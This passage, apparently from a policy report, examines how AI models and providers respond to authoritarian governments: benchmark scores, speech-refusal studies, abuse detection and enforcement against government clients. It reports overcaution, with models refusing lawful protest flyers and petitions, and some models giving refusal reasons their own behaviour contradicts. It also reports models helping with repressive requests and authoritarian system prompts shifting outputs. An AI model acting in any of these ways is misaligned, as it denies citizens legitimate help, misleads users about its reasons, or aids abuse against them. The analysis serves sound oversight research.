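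A later version of the eval used 103 held-out scenarios, which testers keep from the public. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post by Live in the Future, copied the results for 20 models from the eval's website on 20 July 2026. The table compares an older and a newer model from each of six companies by the share of scenarios each model resisted.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 83.5% | Claude Opus 4.8: 86.4% |
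| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 75.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85.4% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 0% | Muse Spark 1.1: 91.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 25.2% | Grok 4.5: 66.0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus: 38.8% | Qwen 3.7 Plus: 45.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2: 1.0% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 11.7% |

The newer model resisted more in every pair, although Anthropic's gain was three scenarios out of 103, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8. Meta went from last place to a tie for first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, resisted in 90.3% of scenarios, compared with 53.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A buyer or regulator therefore needs the score of the exact model in the contract, because a company's name or home country is a poor guide to how its models respond.

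The blog post is a second-hand source, and its breakdown by difficulty is unreliable. It reports that Llama 4 Maverick resisted every direct request, which is impossible for a model that scored zero overall. It also concludes that Claude Fable 5 is of little practical use because it "refuses 91% of requests". But Hall's scenarios contain only harmful requests, so a high score doesn't measure how the model treats a tax clerk or a student.

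### The version a ministry gets

Hall tested models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a customer can add ahead of every request. Most government products have one. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes, such as support for harming people when the authorities approve. It used psychological questionnaires, invented situations and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects. The models agreed with authoritarian statements fairly often in the questionnaires but seldom endorsed such views in the realistic tasks. Adding a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of the 17 models promote authoritarianism more.

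This test measures the opinions in a model's answers rather than its willingness to help a police force, and it was entirely in English. It is most relevant to public chatbots. A ministry that writes the system prompt for a citizens' information chatbot could make it present obedience to the government as normal, even if the provider's public version would not.

A government may also receive a different model from the one the public uses. *Claude's Constitution*, by Amanda Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The Intercept's documents on the Pentagon contracts, which included a disputed clause about "minimal refusal rates", suggest what a security agency might ask for. A provider should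 therefore repeat its tests on the version it supplies, with the client's system prompt in place, and give the results to the oversight body named in the contract.

### Refusing a government's critics

A model can also fail people by refusing their requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested for this in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 the Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Türkiye) enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or do not enforce them.

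On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers located mostly in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking. It also told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which, if anything, should have reduced refusals.

Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both permissive and restrictive countries. The gap between the two groups came from the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board shortens to Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16% of requests about permissive countries and 59% about restrictive ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%, respectively.

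Some models gave reasons that their own behaviour contradicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Türkiye's President Erdoğan four times out of five, once stating that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". But it made all five flyers requested against President Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro told the Australian user that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king. According to the Board, such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused and may mislead people who take them as company policy.

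Nobody outside the companies knows the cause. Board member Nicolas Suzor wrote in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. A country that punishes criticism may produce less of it for models to learn from, or safety training may have made models cautious about subjects that seem dangerous. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. That looks more like caution about a sensitive subject than obedience to a law, although the study can't settle the question.

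A model might also refuse in order to protect the user, since someone in Thailand could go to prison over a flyer about the king. But the model can warn people about that risk and let them decide. Refusing both an exile in Sydney and a student in Bangkok ignores the different dangers they face.

The Board tested only two kinds of critical material, in English, and used developer interfaces rather than consumer chatbots. Several of the models were already out of date. Refusal rates were about the same for both groups of countries when the Board asked for opinions or for content involving violence, so the gap is specific to producing criticism. The Board's choice of countries also limits what the results can show about fragile democracies. Türkiye, an electoral autocracy, is the only place in the restrictive group that resembles a fragile democracy. It was also the one whose president Gemini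 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick criticised every time.

### The same request about China

The Oversight Board compared countries that differ in many ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 72 requests as if from ordinary citizens seeking help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition about pensions or an article on election rules. Each request had three versions, set in Chinese cities, in cities of a foreign democracy such as France or Canada, and in invented towns. Only the place and the word for the government differed between versions.

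Four models from Chinese companies refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign democracies and 28.5% of those about the invented towns. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but refused for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. The four American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others.

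The Chinese-developed models also refused requests to organise something more often than requests to express or research a view alone (59.7% against 32.6%). Even among requests supporting the government, organising raised the refusal rate from 23.6% to 53.7%. Political scientists have found that Chinese censorship, similarly, often tolerates complaints but suppresses attempts to gather people. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone.

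Liu and colleagues ran the experiment again in Chinese. Outright refusals of requests about China became less common, but 23% of the answers to political requests avoided the task in other ways, for instance by sending the user to an official complaints office. In English the figure was 2%. A test that counts only explicit refusals would score these answers as compliance.

The evidence that Chinese regulation caused any of this is weaker. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese-developed models are especially strict about political requests compared with other harmful ones. They found a gap of 18.4 percentage points, but about a quarter of the ways of dividing the same eight models into two groups would give a gap at least that large. The gap disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The experiment with place names is more convincing because it compares each model with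 itself, but it can't separate the effect of regulation from that of training data or company caution.

Ministries and newspapers in fragile democracies may end up using Chinese models, since some of the cheapest models with open weights are Chinese. Every copy would contain any restrictions in the weights. The study does not establish how such a model would respond to a request about a petition in Nairobi, because its foreign settings were established democracies.

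### Two opposite errors

A model can err by helping a ruler repress people or by refusing to help a citizen who criticises a ruler. A single refusal rate can't measure both errors. Suppose a tester gives two models the same 100 requests, 50 from officials who want to silence critics and 50 from the critics. If one model refuses all the officials and none of the critics, and the other does the reverse, both have a refusal rate of 50%.

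| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials refused | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Critics refused | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |

Models A and B have identical refusal rates, but A mostly protects the critics and B mostly protects the officials. Testing only the officials' requests would have ranked a model that refuses everything first, and testing only the critics' requests could have done the same for a model that complies with every request.

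A model can both comply with authoritarian requests and refuse to criticize restrictive governments, so reducing one error need not increase the other. DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80% of Hall's direct authoritarian requests, yet it refused 35% of the Oversight Board's requests for criticism of restrictive governments. Llama 4 Maverick resisted none of the 103 held-out scenarios and refused 30% of the requests for criticism. Changing how often such models refuse across the board would not fix both errors, because more refusals would harm dissidents and fewer would help the secret police.

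Providers usually test for unnecessary refusals with requests that only look dangerous, such as a harmless question containing a violent word. *Blind Refusal* (2026) identifies a kind of unnecessary refusal that these tests miss, in which the user does want to break a rule but the rule is illegitimate. In one example, a journalist under authoritarian censorship asks two chatbots for help, and one gives useful advice on evading it. A model that treats all rule-breaking as harmful would refuse the journalist.

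Anthropic scores harmful compliance and excessive refusal separately. Askell and Carlsmith write that, to the company, the risks of excessive caution "are just as real" as those of harm, and the system card reports that Opus 4.8 refuses legitimate requests less often than Opus 4.7. However, that measure covers every kind of legitimate request, so a model could improve on it by answering more chemistry questions and still refuse to write protest flyers.

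A provider about to launch a chatbot in Orvania could test it with pairs of requests. In one pair, an official asks for a file on the people who organised a march, and an organiser asks for a flyer advertising the next one. In another, a minister's aide and an opposition candidate each ask for a speech about the law on false statements, and the model should write both. The provider would run the pairs in Orvania's languages, then replace Orvania with Norway to see whether the answers change. Local lawyers and journalists would judge whether each person got the help they asked for, so that a polite evasion counts as a refusal. The provider would publish how often the model helped with abusive requests and how often it refused legitimate ones.

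### Should a model judge an elected official?

Some people object to models making these decisions at all. An official's request for help to "streamline content moderation workflows" could refer to routine administration or censorship, depending on facts the model can't see. A model that refused everything open to abuse would be useless for most government work. The case for deferring to elected governments is also stronger here than in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which was about a few limits in a contract. A model that judges officials would raise the question of whether to defer thousands of times a day.

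Hall partly agrees. He does not want models to judge the morality of every project they work on, but he thinks they should be able to recognise what they are helping to build, which his results suggest they often can't. Laws, regulators and contracts should then determine when they refuse. This division of labour makes sense where those institutions work, but if the incumbent controls the laws and regulators, refusal depends mostly on the contract and the provider's published rules.

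Hall's position also leaves open what a model should do when it recognises a problem that no rule settles. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes completed his tasks while warning that the project looked concerning. A warning is better than silence, but its only reader may be the official who wanted the project. Hall accepts that a sufficiently powerful official will always find a way around a model's guardrails, and he wants to design rules outside the model to restrain such people.

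However, a model has options between obeying and refusing. Suppose a developer at Orvania's software firm asks it to remove the check that stops police from opening patients' notes without a court order. The developer may be testing the software, or may have instructions from the interior ministry. The model could leave the check in place, explain why, and ask for a document authorising the change, while the system records the exchange in logs that the data protection commissioner can inspect. This would delay an honest developer by about an hour, while a dishonest one would have to forge an authorisation or find another tool.

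## Monitoring use, enforcing the rules and telling the public

Logs protect Orvania's patients only if somebody reads them. Providers can't read every request, so they use software to flag suspicious activity, take tips from outsiders about what the software misses, and employ investigators to work out what happened. Almost all the enforcement actions that providers have published involve ordinary accounts, which they can close in minutes with little explanation. A government client is harder to cut off because it has a contract and lawyers, its citizens depend on the service, and it can arrest the provider's local staff.

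### From a signal to a finding

Suppose that ten weeks before Orvania's election, someone uses one login at a provincial clinic to send the assistant 140 requests in a night. Each request is for a summary of the notes of patients treated for bruises, broken fingers or eye irritation on one of three dates when police broke up protests. The provider's classifier, a small model that scores requests for signs of misuse, flags the login because nurses normally ask about one patient at a time.

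Providers seldom rely on classifiers alone. Anthropic used automated safeguards and human investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Outside tips led it to some of the influence operations described earlier. In Orvania, a tip might come from a nurse who noticed a police officer at the clinic's computer.

People can also use tips to silence critics. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Other complaints against dissidents supposedly included fake screenshots made by AI. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. An incumbent could use the same tactic against an opposition party's chatbot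 account, so a provider should not ban an account based on the number of complaints alone.

The investigator first looks for innocent explanations. An epidemiologist at Orvania's health ministry might be studying injuries, or someone might have stolen the login. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals stole an organisation's AI keys, the credentials that let software use a model, from its software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other targets. A provider that assumed the account holder was responsible would have blamed the victim.

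Attribution involves separate claims about what the account did, who was using it, whom that person worked for, and who gave the order. In Orvania, the logs show that the requests came from the provincial police headquarters' network, but the login belongs to a clinic administrator. The provider can therefore state that somebody on the police network used a clinic login to search for injured protesters. It has no evidence that the interior minister knew, and it should not imply that he did.

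### Why most flags are wrong

In this example with invented numbers, a provider has 200 government clients, four of which (2%) are misusing the service. The provider's detector catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 5% of the other clients.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the service | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Not misusing it | 9.8 | 186.2 | 196 |
| Total | 13.4 | 186.6 | 200 |

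On average, 3.6 of the 13.4 flags are correct, or about 27%. Most are wrong because innocent clients outnumber guilty ones by 49 to one, so even a small error rate among the innocent produces more flags than a high detection rate among the guilty. An unflagged client may still be guilty. If the detector's misses are independent, there is about a one in three chance that it fails to flag at least one of the four guilty clients.

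The share of correct flags depends on how common misuse is. If 10% of the government clients were misusing the service, two-thirds of the flags would be correct. If one in a thousand of a million ordinary accounts were misusing it, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct, and about 50,000 would be false. The provider therefore needs a much more precise detector for ordinary accounts, and a quick appeal for people it bans by mistake. But investigators can examine all thirteen flags a year on government clients.

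If the investigators confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 10% of the false ones, they would be left with about 3.2 guilty clients and one innocent one, so 77% of their findings would be right. A second, equally reliable check would raise that to about 97%, but the provider would have missed about one of the four abusers. These figures also assume that the checks' errors are independent. A reviewer who reads the same messages as the classifier may be misled by the same ambiguous wording, so the second check should use different evidence, such as network records, a public tender or a witness.

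The errors would affect some real clients more than others. A police force investigating real crimes asks about suspects, phones and addresses every day, so a detector may flag it every month while missing worse conduct by a tax office. A long record of flags against one agency may only mean that its lawful work resembles misuse.

### Choosing a response

An automatic flag is enough to justify a closer look, or a block that the provider can reverse within an hour. It is not enough to justify an accusation. The provider can choose among four main responses:

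- A warning suits a minor breach that has hurt nobody, such as an official who pastes a rally speech into a ministry's tool.
- Narrowed access removes one function, login or agency. It suits cases where the evidence is incomplete but the harm could be severe.
- Suspension stops the service, or a larger part of it, while the client answers strong evidence.
- A ban ends access for good. It suits a client whose leaders ordered the abuse, or one that repeats it after a suspension.

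In Orvania the provider copies the logs to a place the government can't reach, then blocks summaries of more than one patient's notes. Nurses barely notice the change, but the police can no longer get the information they wanted. The provider then informs the data protection commissioner and asks the health ministry for an explanation. The ministry says it did not know about the searches and asks for a new administrator password. If the same searches resume from another clinic, the provider suspends the note-writing function and keeps the treatment guidelines available.

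An ordinary user would have lost the account that night. The two processes differ at almost every step:

| Step | Ordinary account | Government client |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The provider can usually read the conversations | It may have only usage and billing records |
| Identity | Often hidden behind a foreign phone number or a VPN, which masks the user's location | A known agency, but not always a known person |
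| First contact | Often none, since a warning helps the user hide | The client, or its oversight body if the client's leaders may be responsible |
| Usual first response | Ban | Block one login or function |
| Right of reply | An appeal after the ban | Written findings and a deadline, before any permanent step |
| Telling other companies | Websites, account names and habits | The method, and the client's name only if the contract allows it or the harm is severe |

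The client's greater protection is reasonable when patients depend on the service, but it also gives a guilty ministry time to delete evidence. The provider should therefore save the logs before it contacts the client, and it should not wait for the reply deadline to impose a block.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a technology company cutting off part of a government client. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that Israel's military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to compile information gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and in May it announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or in the ministry's government cloud,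 which other companies supported.

The Guardian and two partner publications reported on the stored phone calls on 6 August and identified the unit responsible as Unit 8200, which handles signals intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the system reportedly captured millions of calls a day, and leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

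Microsoft's president reported the first findings to employees on 25 September. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, which contained evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company had found no violation four months earlier. Between the two reviews, people outside the company had made a precise allegation, and Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A provider that doesn't read its clients' content therefore needs a way for outsiders with such information to reach it.

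Microsoft disabled subscriptions used by one unit, which it did not name. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and so did most of the contract, according to Hossam Nasr, a former employee who had campaigned against it. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products* reports that an Israeli security official told the AP the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. The official had a motive to play down the loss, but the unit had also had time to prepare. Microsoft announced the decision seven weeks after The Guardian's article, and the unit appears to have moved the recordings within days of publication. An early order to preserve the data, or a temporary block on exporting it, might have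 helped more than a later cut-off.

The local office was another weak point. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft Israel had left after an inquiry into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of the company's systems. The inquiry had extended to other military units. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Globes relied largely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment. Even employees who have done nothing wrong can be in a difficult position, because staff with a government security clearance may know about a breach that the law forbids them to report to headquarters. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes plans to change how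 Microsoft oversees these employees. The company has also opened an anonymous channel for any employee to report misuse.

In May 2026 EFF and four other rights groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The summary Microsoft released in June confirmed the earlier conclusions and stated that the ministry had a chance to show it had complied with the terms. It did not name the unit, give the amount of data or mention the departures from the Israeli office. Even so, Microsoft has disclosed more than any AI lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published any case in which they warned, restricted or suspended a contracted government client for misuse.

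Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War was about the terms of their contract, not a breach of them, so it is not an example of enforcement. Anthropic could not have detected a breach anyway. OpenAI is better placed to act because it keeps its own safeguards around its classified service, but it has not publicly reported using them to enforce the contract against the Department.

### What a ban can't stop

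A ban ends a user's access to one company's model but does not remove anything the model has already produced. Lakana 360, the Malian surveillance platform, does not need Claude to run. One of the Iranian units had finished the browser extension that collected people's identities before Anthropic closed the unit's accounts. Enforcement works much better against an unfinished system. Anthropic caught the surveillance vendor S2T during a pilot and found no evidence that the later stages of its platform had reached real targets.

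Banned users also come back. OpenAI banned a Russian operation called Stop News in 2024 and banned new accounts run by the same operators a year later. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes them writing scripts with ChatGPT and making the videos with another company's model, which OpenAI could not identify. Anthropic expects the person behind the Bangladeshi fake news, who had already used 29 accounts, to try again. Providers respond by tracking habits such as repeated templates, working hours and batch sizes, which are harder to change than an email address. Some users buy access through unauthorised resellers instead of from the provider.

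Users who run a model themselves are the hardest to stop. According to the user who planned the campaign against Japan's prime minister, Chinese police operations already used local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. Any government with its own servers can do the same, and one with a large budget can change suppliers. According to Globes, Israeli defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

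Bans and publicity still make an operation harder to run. After OpenAI and Meta wrote about Stop News, the French agency VIGINUM found that the operators' use of AI images had "fallen drastically". An operation that has to rebuild its accounts in the week before a vote may not recover in time. When a ban can't stop a system from being used, publishing how it works can help people protect themselves. For example, a journalist in Bamako who reads that Lakana 360 recognises voices will know that a new SIM card won't hide her.

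### Whom to tell when the state is the offender

Providers normally pass evidence of serious crime to the authorities. In Orvania that would mean telling the police that their own officers had searched clinic records, so the provider should go first to the data protection commissioner. If she had lost her independence, it could turn to a court with a record of ruling against the government, then to a regional or UN human rights body. It should share the evidence with only a few recipients. The Emirati user whom Anthropic banned had compiled files on UN investigators, so a provider should assume that some governments also watch the people who receive complaints about them.

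The provider's home government may care more about its alliance with the offender than about the victims. A regulator in the country that hosts the data may have more reason to act. Globes reported that Microsoft feared legal trouble in Europe because some of the Israeli military's data was on European servers. If Orvania's patient notes are stored in another country, that country's privacy regulator may have authority over them, and Orvania's prime minister can't dismiss the regulator's staff.

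Providers should tell people they have been targeted before telling the public, and they often know who those people are. One Iranian unit used Claude to pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts, few enough for a provider to contact everyone. In describing its response, Anthropic mentions bans and better detection but no warning to the people on the list. It may have warned them without saying so, since publicity could put some of them at risk.

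A badly delivered warning can cause harm. Police may already be reading the target's email, and an unexpected message claiming that the government is watching looks like a trap. Another Iranian user in Anthropic's report built malicious web pages around tools for evading censorship, so people in Iran have good reason to distrust such messages. The provider should therefore work through a lawyer, union or digital security group that the target already trusts. The warning should state what the officials obtained and when, and what the person can do now, without revealing how the provider found out. In Orvania the nurses' union could contact injured patients in person, without having to mention the protests in writing.

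Anthropic gives other companies technical details such as web addresses, account names and the identifier that tied about 70 fake news sites to one operator. They can search their own services for these details without receiving the targets' names. A provider can also share a client's pattern of misuse this way, though a rival that knows the market may guess who the client is.

### Publishing close to a vote

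A provider that discovers an influence operation five days before an election can affect the result whether it publishes its findings or waits. It should stop the operation at once and tell the platforms that carry the posts. Deciding whether to tell the public is harder, because the effect of a mistaken accusation can't be undone once people have voted. Providers do make mistakes. OpenAI placed the Stop News operation in category 3 of the Breakout Scale in 2024 and lowered it to category 2 a year later, after researchers showed that its supposed partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

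The provider can deal with part of this problem by exposing false content before it knows who is responsible. If thousands of messages give Orvania's voters the wrong polling date, the provider should publish examples and a correction within hours, even if it doesn't know who wrote them. It should name a party or government only when independent evidence supports the link. If it has that evidence before the vote, it should publish the finding, because withholding it would protect whoever ran the operation. If the link is still uncertain, the provider should wait to name anyone, and should announce that it is investigating only if voters need to know about the content.

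A provider has to apply the same disclosure rule whichever party benefits. Before the election campaign begins, it could promise to publish every confirmed case of misuse within 14 days, or sooner if a vote falls in that period. Otherwise it will be deciding case by case which party to embarrass. Before Ghana's 2024 election, OpenAI closed accounts that were promoting the vice-president, but it didn't describe the operation publicly until 2025. The operation reached few people, so the delay probably did voters little harm, but a more successful one would have called for earlier disclosure.

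### Naming rivals, allies and clients

Critics say AI companies name their home country's rivals more readily than its allies or their own clients, and OpenAI's reports give them some support. In June 2026 OpenAI devoted a whole report to two groups of accounts that probably came from China. One complained that American data centres raised electricity prices. The other criticised US technology policy and appeared to belong to a network that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. The activity concerned OpenAI's business but reached almost nobody. OpenAI rated it category 1, the lowest, and conceded that it did not seem to have shifted opinion. In August OpenAI published a report on Russian accounts.

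Part of this pattern has innocent explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so any account there breaks the rules, and a Chinese official who wants to use ChatGPT has to hide. An official in an allied country can sign up openly, and may have a contract with an exception for activity that would get a Chinese user banned. Russia and China also run large influence campaigns, so investigators have more to find.

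The companies do sometimes name US allies. Anthropic connected four of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report to states or their media: two to Russia, one to Iran and one to the United Arab Emirates, a close US partner. It also named S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, and a French advertising agency. OpenAI named the firm that promoted the president of the Philippines, another US ally. These cases weaken the charge about allies, but they all involved ordinary accounts, and none concerned a government that was paying the company that exposed it. No threat report appears to have accused an American agency.

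A provider has reasons to protect its clients' names. The contract may require confidentiality, the finding of a violation may be wrong, and the government may take revenge on local staff. But those reasons apply almost equally to a ministry in Orvania and to the Pentagon, and the people under surveillance need to know in both cases. The provider can write into each contract a right to publish enforcement action after giving notice. It can also publish its standard of proof and let an independent reviewer see every confirmed case, including the unpublished ones, and report whether the provider treated clients and allies the same as rivals.

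Even without names, it would help if the provider published yearly totals of its government clients, the flags it investigated, and the warnings, restrictions and suspensions that followed. It should also state how many clients it cannot monitor. In the invented example, 200 clients would produce about 13 flags a year. If a provider of that size reported none, outsiders could reasonably ask whether it was monitoring its clients.

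## Staying, narrowing the contract or leaving

Suppose Orvania's courts uphold the prime minister's narrow victory. Two months later parliament dismisses the data protection commissioner, and the government transfers the clinics' patient notes to the interior ministry's data centre. The transfer breaks the contract, but the health ministry did not want the transfer, and nurses in 240 clinics rely on the assistant. The provider can stay and press the government to reverse the transfer, narrow the contract to safer uses, or leave.

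*Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023), a note from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), warns that leaving under public pressure may help a company's reputation without improving outcomes for people in the country. The provider should therefore compare how staying, narrowing the contract or leaving would affect Orvania's patients and the protesters the police are looking for.

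### What gives a provider influence

In the UN Guiding Principles, leverage means a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing a harm. According to the commentary on Principle 19, a company that is only linked to a harm should use whatever leverage it has and try to gain more if it has too little. If it can't gain more, it should consider ending the relationship, after credibly assessing how leaving could damage people's rights.

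According to the commentary, leaving is harder when a relationship is "crucial", meaning the other party supplies something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. A ministry that buys a chatbot does not meet that definition, however much it pays. A government that supplies the land and electricity for a provider's largest data centre might meet it. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. A company that stays must be able to show that it is still working to reduce the harm, and must accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences.

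Businesses typically have little leverage over governments, according to *Business in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Contexts* by BSR, an organisation that advises companies on sustainability. An AI provider has more than most while it runs the model on its own servers, because it can switch off a single function overnight and the government will want each new version. It loses most of that leverage when it installs a model on the government's machines. Investing in the country, as OpenAI is doing in Singapore, can also reduce a provider's leverage.

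The commentary suggests increasing leverage by offering incentives or training and by working with others. In Orvania the provider could offer the health ministry a better model once the notes are back on independent servers. It could also approach whoever pays for the clinics, since a foreign donor may have more influence than a software company. Norway's foreign ministry, for example, donated one of the Serbian police's phone-extraction devices, according to Amnesty International. Rival providers could announce the same minimum terms, so that a ministry can't get weaker ones by turning to a competitor, but they should consult competition lawyers before agreeing to refuse a customer.

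A demand works best when the client can tell exactly how to meet it. "Respect patients' rights" is too vague for the ministry to act on. If the provider instead demands that the ministry move the notes to the university hospital's servers within 30 days and let an independent auditor confirm it, the health minister has a specific proposal to take to the cabinet.

### The argument that a rival will step in

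Companies that stay often argue that a worse company would replace them. *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, accepts that a country's situation might worsen if companies less committed to human rights take over. A simple calculation shows how strong this argument is in a particular case.

Suppose that if the provider leaves, another supplier replaces it with probability s, and the replacement is q times as useful for the harmful purpose as the provider's own model. On average, a share s × q of the harm then continues, so leaving averts 1 − s × q. With s = 0.8 and q = 0.7, 56% of the harm continues and leaving averts 44%. Staying averts more harm only if the provider's leverage would avert more than 44%. If the provider estimates a 50% chance of winning conditions that would remove 80% of the harm, it can expect to avert 40% by staying, slightly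 less than by leaving.

The table shows the share of the harm that leaving averts for other values.

| | q = 0.4 | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| s = 0.8 | 68% | 44% | 20% |
| s = 1 | 60% | 30% | 0% |

Pakistan is a clear example of replacement. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) traces the country's national firewall, which blocks websites and VPNs, to equipment the Canadian company Sandvine supplied from 2018. Sandvine left in 2023, and that year technology from China's Geedge Networks went into a more advanced version. JURIST's *Investigation ties foreign companies to Pakistan mass surveillance system* (2025) adds that the new firewall includes servers Sandvine had sold, so Sandvine's old equipment helped its successor. In this case s turned out to be 1, and q was probably above 1.

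A government can download an AI model with open weights, which makes it easier to obtain than a firewall. The threat reports suggest a high s for security agencies. Lakana 360 in Mali already runs on local models, and Chinese police operations do too, according to one user. But these agencies persisted, and offices that gave up after a ban don't appear in the published cases, so those cases probably exaggerate s. A ministry without engineers or servers would also find it much harder to switch.

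The value of q depends on the task. Lakana 360 writes its dossiers with local models, so for summarising intercepted records q may be close to 1. Designing the platform was harder, and the consultant relied on Claude for most of the engineering, so q was probably lower there. The value can also exceed 1 if the provider's safeguards were blocking much of the harm. In Hall's tests, DeepSeek's models resisted far fewer authoritarian requests than Claude did, and anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less. Those tests measured willingness rather than skill, so they don't give a value for q. If, for example, q were 1.5 and s 0.8, leaving would increase the harm by 20%.

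Replacing a provider also takes time. The accounts that praised Azerbaijan's government were silent for about two months after OpenAI banned their operators. If an election is eight months away and a rival needs three months to take over, leaving averts 65% of the harm before the vote, compared with 44% if the rival took over immediately.

A provider can negotiate first and leave if the talks fail. Suppose it spends two months of the coming year negotiating, with the same 50% chance of removing 80% of the harm. Even if the harm continues in full during the talks, this averts about 52% of the year's harm on average, more than leaving at once would. If the talks last more than about three and a half months, leaving at once would have been better. Negotiations therefore need a deadline, and the provider should suspend the harmful function while they last.

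### What the sum leaves out

Under the formula, the case for staying is strongest with the worst clients. A secret police force with its own servers and engineers might have s = 0.95 and q = 0.9. Leaving would then avert only about 15% of the harm, so a provider could justify staying by winning one small concession. A provider that earns money from the contract also has a motive to overestimate both numbers.

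Comparing the likely results of staying and leaving doesn't account for a provider's responsibility for its own part in a harm. Under the Principles, a provider that contributes to a harm, for example by compiling files on journalists, must stop even if a rival would take over the work. The comparison is more useful when a provider is only linked to the harm, and for deciding how quickly to leave.

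It also treats s as fixed, although s depends on what other sellers do. A public refusal with reasons can make the next company hesitate, and a sale can reassure it. These effects are unreliable, since OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of War within hours of Anthropic's refusal. They are weaker still on a company like Geedge, which doesn't face the same customers, journalists or regulators as a Canadian company.

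Finally, the sum includes harms but not benefits. Leaving Orvania entirely would take the treatment guidelines away from nurses who have no doctor to ask. The provider should therefore do the sum separately for each use. The guidelines harm nobody, so withdrawing them would prevent nothing. The patient notes function can help police find injured protesters, and the provider can withdraw that function and keep the rest.

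### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Providers face a similar choice over investment. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He said he was not happy that this would probably enrich dictators. But he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without Gulf capital, and that it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

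Amodei's reasoning resembles the replacement argument. He wrote that he would have preferred every AI company to stay out of the Gulf, but that rivals had already gone further by planning data centres there. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region, because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the technology. He argued that a purely financial stake need not give investors any say in the company.

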